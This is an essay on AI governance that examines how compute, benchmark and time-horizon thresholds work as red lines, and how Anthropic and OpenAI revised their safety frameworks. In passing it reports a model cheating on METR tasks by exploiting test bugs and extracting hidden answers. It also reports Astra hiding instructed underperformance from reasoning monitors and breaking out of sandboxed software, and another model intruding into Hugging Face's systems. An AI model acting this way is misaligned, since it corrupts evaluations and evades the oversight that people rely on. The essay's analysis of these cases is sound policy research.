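Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds is very strong when they serve as red lines, but weaker when they serve as a first filter. If a regulator uses 10^25 FLOP to decide which models to examine, examining a harmless model above the threshold wastes some time, and the developer can contest the classification. Missing a dangerous model below it is a more serious mistake. EU law lets the Commission designate such a model anyway, but someone has to notice it first. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

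If regulators keep raising a compute threshold so that it covers only the largest few models, as the EU definition suggests, their workload stays manageable but the permitted level of capability rises. To hold that level constant, they would have to lower the threshold by two-thirds or more every year. Governments are unlikely to do this because the threshold would soon cover far more developers.

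### What the four questions show

The same four questions that separated the laboratory games from real limits give different answers for training compute and for chips.

| Question | Training compute | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Does something change in kind at the limit? | No | No |
| Can outsiders see the crossing? | Seldom, because developers report their own figures | Usually for a chip's design, less so for resale and rental |
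| Would opposed observers agree that it happened? | Far above the number, yes. Near it, they could dispute the estimate and what to include | On a chip's performance, yes. On who is really using it, often not |
| Is a named party committed to a stated response? | The Commission can enforce duties in the EU, but nobody has promised to stop a training run | The Commerce Department requires licenses, but can decide to grant them |

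Limits on chips are easier to check than limits on training compute, because anyone who buys a chip can test it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no government had an independent technical way to verify the training compute a developer reported. Inspectors could eventually close much of that gap by examining data centres.

But the H200 shows that inspection can't guarantee a limit will be enforced. Everybody agreed on what the chip could do and that it was over the limit, and the government still allowed its sale. Washington had done much the same with Pakistan's enriched uranium, although it announced the H200 decision openly and could argue that the sales served its interests.

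## Benchmark scores and time horizons as limits

A regulator could set limits on benchmark scores or time horizons instead of counting chips or operations. But the people who run the tests must make choices about scoring and equipment. When a model is near a limit, those choices can determine whether it crosses, and a developer can then deny crossing it without lying.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

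The best-known estimates are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. It has a model attempt a large set of software tasks that skilled people have also done, and compares how often the model succeeds with how long each task took the people. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

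chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and b controls how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours.

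Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. A law that set a limit of 16 hours would also have to state a success rate, because the same model's time horizon is only four hours at an 80% success rate.

The curve is based on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time the human working time doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who used the first increase to predict when a model would make the second would expect it too early.

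The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. None of these models had changed. A 55% rise would take a model's estimate from 11 hours to 17, past a limit of 16 hours, without its developer doing anything.

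### One model on both sides of a 16-hour line

Suppose that before OpenAI finished GPT-5.6 Sol, a government had drawn a red line at a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. When METR (2026) tested the model that June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model submitted code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

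METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Side of a 16-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Under |
| Discard those attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Over |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where it considers its tasks reliable.

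Each rule has some merit. A model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its skill. But counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. And for some dangers, such as AI systems breaking into computers, a regulator would want to know whether a model can find and exploit a hidden weakness.

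If a government attached a red line to METR's usual rule, the rule would also favour models that cheat. Of two equally capable models, the one that cheats more would get a lower time horizon and be more likely to stay under the limit. The difference could be large. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. Those rates come from tasks other than METR's, but they suggest that any scoring rule would favour some companies over others.

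Even if everyone accepted METR's usual rule, the interval of 5 to 40 hours would include the line. Intervals this wide are not unusual. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to Aigazine.

METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement was probably sound for one model, but if evaluators rely on the trend every time, each model in a long series can look normal beside the last. METR had earlier called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Even the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about four times that, although METR changed its tasks between the two evaluations.

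### Two scores on the same day

One model can land on both sides of a limit even without cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A red line at 80% would have fallen between them.

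The scores differ because of the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down as it played. The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed for the model. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. The best run with this harness cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

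With the standard harness, Astra's score also varied with the reasoning effort the testers set, from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the other harness, its score never fell below 96.7%.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which it regards as measuring different things. The score from the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Journalists, including some at The Next Web, soon mixed the two up. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower score came from the standard harness.

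The higher score is usually the more relevant one for a red line, because people who want to do harm will use the best tools they can get. But those tools keep improving after a model's release, and they can greatly affect its score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to speed up a small program that runs on an AI chip. The model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about eight hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about forty hours to reach a 300-fold one. If a limit had been set at either of those points, the model would have been under it with the standard software and over it with the experimental version.

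### When a model passes every test

Developers often use tests to rule a danger out. If a job includes many small tasks and a model can't do them, it can't do the job. Failing such a test is good evidence that the model is below the threshold, but passing is weak evidence that it is above, since the job may also require things that nobody tested. Once models pass nearly all the tests, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer rule the danger out, though it was never designed to show that the danger is present.

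Anthropic reached this point in February 2026 with Opus 4.6. The company's safety framework, which it rewrote later that month, had a capability threshold for the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests meant to rule out this ability. In one test, the task was to speed up the training of a small language model. An expert's solution ran four times faster than the original, and Opus 4.6's ran 34 times faster. On a second set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, above the cut-off of 0.6, which its predecessor had already slightly exceeded.

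Opus 4.6 missed the targets on other tests. It passed only 66% of the harder tests in a compiler-writing task, where the target was 90%. On a test for a lower threshold, it solved about 21 of 45 difficult programming problems and needed 22.5. Anthropic concluded that the model was in a "gray zone" but below the threshold, because the threshold requires dependable work over long periods and the tests were mostly short.

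Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since solving short problems isn't the same as holding down a research job. But a developer that chooses the tests, sees a model pass them, and then says that passing isn't conclusive has no test left that could stop it.

Anthropic tested its models on a set of questions about unusual biology. Biology PhDs scored 14% in a preliminary trial on part of the set, while the company's three latest models scored about 49%, 52% and 60%. Anthropic said it did not know what score would be alarming. It declined to treat the results as strong evidence of safety, because comparing each model with the one before could have a "frog-boiling effect" that hid the crossing of an important threshold.

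Evaluators can write harder tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR added tasks that take people much longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks leave models more room to fail, but people have to grade them, and graders can disagree. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same update, reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

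### Sixteen members of staff

With its automatic tests saturated, Anthropic based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of sixteen of its technical staff. The survey asked whether the model had a more than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software.

Of sixteen people, eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic directly contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible, and then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold.

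Anthropic explained that several of the five had given other answers that didn't fit. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, and some said it made them only slightly more productive. The company said that, when asked again, they turned out to have had an easier or different threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that Anthropic had followed up only the answers that implied higher risk. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think the pressure had been strong. But it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question again, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate. Fifteen participants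 thought the chance was below 50%, and one had not directly answered when asked again.

Rechecking answers that look confused is good practice, and Anthropic may well have been right about all five. But a recheck limited to those five could only lower the count. If two or three of the other eleven had also misread the question or given inconsistent answers, nobody would have found out. Anthropic could have avoided this by questioning all sixteen again.

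The survey's wording was probably a bigger weakness. METR noted that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. Staff also read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs to the threshold decision, which METR thought might have encouraged reassuring answers.

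METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Evidence from use is available only after a model is released, which is too late for a limit meant to prevent the release.

A different survey result would have changed little about what Anthropic did. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to protect the model against theft, which it was already doing, and to publish an argument that it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals. It prepared a report on those risks anyway, partly so that its compliance would not depend on such a subjective judgement. If the threshold had required Anthropic to withdraw the model, the sixteen answers would have mattered far more.

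### Test scores and laboratory work

A model can also pass a test without being much help in practice. On a benchmark of difficult virology questions, human experts average 22%, and Anthropic reported 48% for Opus 4.6. Under a limit based on that score, the model would appear able to give amateurs expert help with a dangerous virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was whether participants completed three central tasks.

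Four people with AI (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models often gave wrong answers when participants needed particular DNA sequences or reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and with so few successes they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This result probably rules out a very large effect for these models and these beginners.

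In an argument about a red line, a developer could cite the trial's main outcome as evidence that high scores on virology questions do not matter much. A critic could reply that the models are out of date, that better-trained users might get more from them, and that the range includes a more than twofold increase. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

Such trials are also slow. GPT-5 came out while the participants were still working, and the results appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If applying a limit required laboratory evidence about each new model, a newer model would usually be out by the time the evidence was available.

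Similar gaps may exist in other kinds of work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI does in practice, because tests favour tidy tasks with computer-checkable answers. He cites data from OpenAI and Google showing that when their own staff use AI, it succeeds on much shorter tasks. If he is right, a model that passed 16 hours on METR's tasks might still be well below that level in a real research group. Ignoring the limit would still be unsafe, since a fast rise from a lower starting point can reach a dangerous level.

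### Who should have to prove it?

When the evidence is this uncertain, much depends on whether the developer must show that a model is below a limit or the regulator must show that it is above it. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted developers to bear the burden of proof.

Suppose every estimate has the same relative uncertainty as the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the lower end of the interval a bit less than half the estimate and the upper end about three and a half times the estimate. A regulator who must show that a model's time horizon is over 16 hours has to wait until the lower end passes 16, when the estimate is about 36, whereas a developer who must show that it is under 16 hours can do so only while the estimate is below about 4.5. Newsroom America reports that time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original chart. At that rate, models take about a year to go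 from 4.5 hours to 36, so moving the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer would bring the response forward by about a year under the same limit.

A strong reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the money and the private test results. Having to prove safety also gives them a reason to pay for precise measurements, whereas they benefit from vague ones if the regulator has to prove that a line was crossed. Because a missed danger may do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution, a chance of danger only slightly above one in ten can justify a response, as in the earlier model. No one could have determined from Anthropic's survey whether the chance was that high.

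The objection to making developers prove that a model is below a limit is that they may be unable to do so even when it is. Nobody can rule out that future software will get more out of a model. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, so the model would fail almost any limit, and so might a harmless model with equally poor data. A strict rule could stop useful products because nobody had written a good enough test, and large companies could afford the testing more easily than small ones. Developers would also have a new reason to choose tests that their models fail.

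The burden of proof could depend on how severe the response is. A developer that can't rule out a threshold could be required to add security and publish its reasoning, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, while a government that wants to ban the model could be required to show that the danger is real. This applies Schelling's advice about dividing a threat to cases of uncertainty. There would be a long period without the stronger response, so the milder precautions would have to be good enough to rely on.

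### Scores and the four questions

A model does not become a different kind of system when its time horizon rises from 15 hours to 17 or its score from 79% to 81%. Anthropic acknowledged this when it wrote that there was no "bright line" at which the risks from AI doing its own research become concerning.

Scores have an advantage over training compute because outsiders can test a public model, whereas developers report compute themselves. But METR says it may skip some models because its capacity is limited, and a staff survey happens entirely inside the company. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the published version of METR's investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research left out some of the findings that mattered most to its conclusions.

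The main weakness of these limits is that opposed observers may not agree on whether a model has crossed them. American and Soviet scientists eventually agreed on how to measure a 150-kiloton explosion, and a kiloton meant the same in 1990 as it had in 1976. Companies and regulators could also agree on a scoring rule, a harness and a set of tasks before testing begins, which would have prevented the argument over GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. But models saturate the tasks within a few years at most, and each time evaluators replace them, everyone has to agree again. By then, they may know whose models would exceed the limit on the new tasks.

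Anthropic had committed to respond with safeguards if a model crossed its threshold, but its own chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety framework made the final decision that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. METR can disagree in public but cannot impose anything. Even its freedom to disagree was limited, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, and OpenAI had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says neither company used this power to change its conclusions.

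## How AI developers have rewritten their own thresholds

Anthropic trained Opus 4.6, wrote the research threshold, chose the tests and decided in advance what a crossing would require. It also judged that the model was below the threshold. Every developer with a safety framework is in much the same position. If it holds a model back, it loses sales and perhaps its lead, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, as it did for the responder described earlier, which suffered only a fifth of it. A developer can also redraw the boundary, which Spain never could in Florida.

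OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns decisions to three groups within the company. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews test results and recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

Developers need some freedom to revise their thresholds, because they wrote the first ones for abilities that no model had. OpenAI called the first edition of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document". But a company will publish much the same announcement whether it has learned something or wants to escape an inconvenient promise.

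### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), summed up the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. It set a red line in the full sense, because Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains.

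Anthropic then changed the parts of this promise one at a time. In October 2024 it set a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. In March 2025 it split this into two thresholds. A model would cross the higher one if it helped achieve two years of average progress in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the higher threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in a year (35²). The split made the policy more precise, but it also let Anthropic respond more mildly when a model crossed the lower threshold.

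The May 2025 change was smaller and came at a more awkward time. Anthropic's third safety level required it to protect a model's weights against theft. From 14 May, those protections no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, roughly meaning employees who have or can get access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Its pledge would have obliged it to delay the release if it could not meet the older requirement in time, and outsiders do not know whether it could have.

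Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed the pledge itself. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reflects the new approach in a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

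Version 3.0 also changed the test for AI research from automating the work of an entry-level researcher to automating, or greatly speeding up, the work of large and leading research teams in fields that include AI. Earlier the same month, Opus 4.6 had been in the "gray zone" around the old threshold. Crossing that threshold would have changed little, but the revision meant the company no longer had to keep explaining why each new model fell short of it.

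In exchange, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. The policy also has rules for outside review, under which METR examined the staff survey. When it announced the new version, the company said that greater transparency and accountability was one of its aims (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic revised the policy four times in its first 29 months, counting version 3.0. It made four more revisions by 8 July 2026, less than five months later, according to the change log in a later edition of the policy. Someone worried about salami tactics would look for frequent small edits, but the number of edits does not show whether they weakened or strengthened the policy. Anthropic posts marked-up copies of the new versions so that anyone can compare them line by line.

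By August the company was saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the measures in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, once before safeguards and once after. It could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and had to stop developing it if that rating was critical. Even the requirement to stop depended on OpenAI's own view of how much its safeguards helped, though people remember it as a plain ban.

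The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the rating given to a model after safeguards and kept two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do before safeguards. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI said that "low" and "medium" had played no operational part in its work, although the 2023 rules allowed a release only if the model was rated medium or below after safeguards. That test can no longer be applied because the medium level has been removed.

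The new instruction for Critical models was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this allowed the company to end the halt by writing down an adequate standard before meeting it. Another passage mostly rules this out by requiring adequate safeguards during development. But OpenAI had not defined the Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon afterwards, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to this level.

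OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of abilities it tracks. It argued that the harms did not meet its definition of severe harm (the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that other policies could deal with them. In 2024, OpenAI had rated its o1 model medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked its release under the old rules. Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for a similar danger, harmful manipulation, to its own framework.

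### If a rival goes first

The most disputed addition allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

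Suppose safeguards could be scored, and OpenAI's scored 100. If a rival released a similar system with safeguards of 60, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to 61. If a third company then released one at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41. The condition about overall risk gives little protection, because a second badly protected system adds less danger once the first is on the market. Two companies with this clause could not undercut each other, since each would have to stay above the other. The pressure to lower safeguards comes from developers without such a rule, and OpenAI would follow them down in steps that could each be defended.

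### Four weeks with Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it had one that might be Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's 2023 framework defined Critical in much the same words, so the company did not move this threshold as its models approached it.

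| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's rating of Astra | Rule that applied | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | A model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls and let the rest continue |
| 1 September | Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, then keep the risk sufficiently low during development | Declared the safeguards sufficient for release |
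| 3 September | Critical | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk before release | Released Astra, with its strongest cyber functions limited to approved users |

These rules come from the April 2025 edition, which OpenAI may have revised before Astra. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) describes a 29-page framework, which is longer than the April 2025 edition. But the definition of Critical that OpenAI quoted in August is almost identical to the 2025 text.

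The halt never visibly took effect, because the public never knew Astra to be both Critical and inadequately protected. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described Astra as only possibly Critical, so the company could apply the milder rule for models that are forecast to reach that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development, a softer word than "halt". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then both confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards good enough.

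OpenAI did hold back work in the meantime, including by pausing some training for two weeks. Its experts had shown that Astra could break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system, and the model found two previously unknown flaws during another test. OpenAI could still have denied that Astra had crossed the threshold by arguing that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. Instead, it interpreted its own vague word against its own interest, which Anthropic did not do with its survey.

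Astra's rating was stricter than OpenAI's response. Someone reading the framework in 2023 would have expected a model with these abilities to be very hard to develop, let alone sell. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first saying that the model might have them.

### How strong were the safeguards?

If a developer relies on safeguards instead of stopping, the outcome depends on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's release safety report, has evidence on both sides. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters should catch some of the rest. Four outside companies tried to defeat the whole system and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

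OpenAI also relies on monitors that watch for unauthorised actions, partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hiding things in that reasoning. In one experiment, testers told both models to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all the cases with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this in secret. In another experiment, a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every successful attack.

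The experimenters had instructed Astra to misbehave, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break security rules without being told to. Even so, hidden underperformance could weaken the capability tests as well as the safeguards. If a model deliberately failed a test, its developer would not see that the model had crossed a threshold and so would not know to respond.

The restrictions on access have a different weakness, which is that much of the protection depends on who is in Daybreak Blue, a program for approved defenders. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an exploit, compared with 92% through the program. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and plans to widen access in stages, which makes sense if defenders need the tools before attackers have them. But unlike a stop, which is either in force or not, a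 list of approved users can grow by one organisation at a time, with no clear point at which limited access becomes general.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so criteria that no AI company meets explain only part of the low scores.

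Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues thought could let standards weaken across the industry. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. When a company publishes neither a change log nor its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has sensibly adapted its commitments or backed away from them.

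The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, so a company would score badly for a vague framework even if its engineers were careful, and well for strong promises even if it ignored them. Scoring also involves judgement. The study appeared before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the top score of 34% is for an earlier version that still contained the pledge to pause.

California's SB 53 may have made developers' frameworks vaguer. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which encourages companies to keep their commitments but also to make them vague enough to be hard to violate.

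### Erosion, correction or replacement

These changes have at least three possible explanations. Competition may be eroding the limits, with each company loosening a promise once keeping it becomes a disadvantage. The companies may be correcting limits that they set badly before they had models to test. Or they may be keeping the same threshold but requiring safeguards, instead of a halt, when a model reaches it.

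The main revisions only partly fit the pattern expected if competition explained everything. In that case, nearly all the changes would loosen the rules, and they would cluster just before a model reached a limit.

| Change | Direction | How close a model was |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic splits its AI research threshold (March 2025) | Mixed | Not close |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion (April 2025) | Looser | One level below the old bar to release |
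| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard (May 2025) | Looser | Eight days before the first model under that standard |
| Google DeepMind adds a manipulation threshold (September 2025) | Tighter | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause and adds risk reports (February 2026) | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure | In the "gray zone" of one threshold |
| OpenAI strengthens monitoring and isolation (August 2026) | Tighter | Possibly over the limit |

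The timing of a revision is weaker evidence of erosion than it may seem. A developer learns most about a limit when a model gets near it, so honest corrections would cluster there too. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, announced that the company would revise the framework. OpenAI did not mention a completed revision when it cleared Astra two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite both to the approach of the Critical level and to an incident in which another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A revision made after the fact could build in stronger safeguards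 or adapt the rules to what the company has already done.

A better test is to judge the next model under both the old and new wording. If Claude Opus 4 would have passed the security standard as it stood on 13 May 2025, the change made no difference to the release and looks like a correction. If it would have failed, the company removed a limit just before it would have affected the release. Anthropic could have published that comparison with little effort.

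Anthropic's new condition about a competitor and OpenAI's clause about a rival both openly give competition as a reason. This doesn't make the companies cynical, since a company that stops alone may do little to reduce the danger if others carry on, and it loses its influence over what they do. But every developer can make that argument at once, so each can wait for another to stop. A pledge to stop only when far enough ahead will rarely apply in a close race, which is when people most want someone to stop. Competition seems to me the best explanation for these conditions, even if Anthropic's reasoning was sincere.

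Replacement better describes OpenAI's handling of Astra. The company kept the threshold where it was, admitted that it had been crossed, and adopted expensive safeguards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It justified the release by those safeguards and did not use the clause about rivals. But the Hugging Face incident might have forced much of the same spending even without the framework.

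Replacement and erosion can happen together, since a company under pressure from rivals would rather build safeguards than stop. The way to tell them apart would be to see whether inadequate safeguards ever keep a finished, valuable model off the market for long. OpenAI's delays in August lasted only weeks. Its reported decision in late September to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that inadequate safeguards can still block a release, provided the company does not release nearly the same model under another name a few months later.

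## Limits on autonomy and on AI improving AI

Anthropic's research threshold and the first red line in the Beijing statement both address the danger that AI systems may speed up AI development until people can no longer follow or control it. The Beijing rule looks firmer because it contains no percentage or test score. Under it, no AI may "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS extended the rule to creating new systems of similar or greater ability, which includes a model training its own successor.

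But approval and assistance can shrink a great deal before they disappear. An engineer who writes a training program and accepts a few lines that an AI system suggests is plainly assisting. A manager who types one sentence describing a goal, gives the system access to the company's computers, and approves the result a week later is arguably assisting too. A company that moved from the first arrangement to the second over three years would have had someone's explicit approval throughout.

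The words "be able to" allow a stricter reading, which would forbid a system that *could* improve itself unaided, even if a person always took part. A company then couldn't comply just by having someone press a button. But testing whether a system can improve itself without people means letting it try, and usually only the developer has the computers and access to do that.

### Five degrees of human involvement

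Most of the published figures on AI's part in AI research come from Anthropic, which measured its own work.

| What AI does | What people still do | Where Anthropic says it is |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests code | Write most of the code and decide everything else | The usual arrangement in 2023–2025 |
| Writes most of the code | Set the task and review the code | More than 80% of merged code in May 2026 |
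| Runs experiments | Set the goal and the measure of success | Better than skilled people on some narrow tasks |
| Leads projects under supervision | Make a general request, correct mistakes, approve the result | 26% of research and development work in August 2026 |
| Chooses the research | Approve it, or nothing | No measured area of work is fully autonomous |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of the company's code written by Claude at 80%. That share was in the low single digits before the company launched Claude Code, its programming tool, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. If a regulator had set a limit of 85%, the company could have been above or below it, depending on which code it counted.

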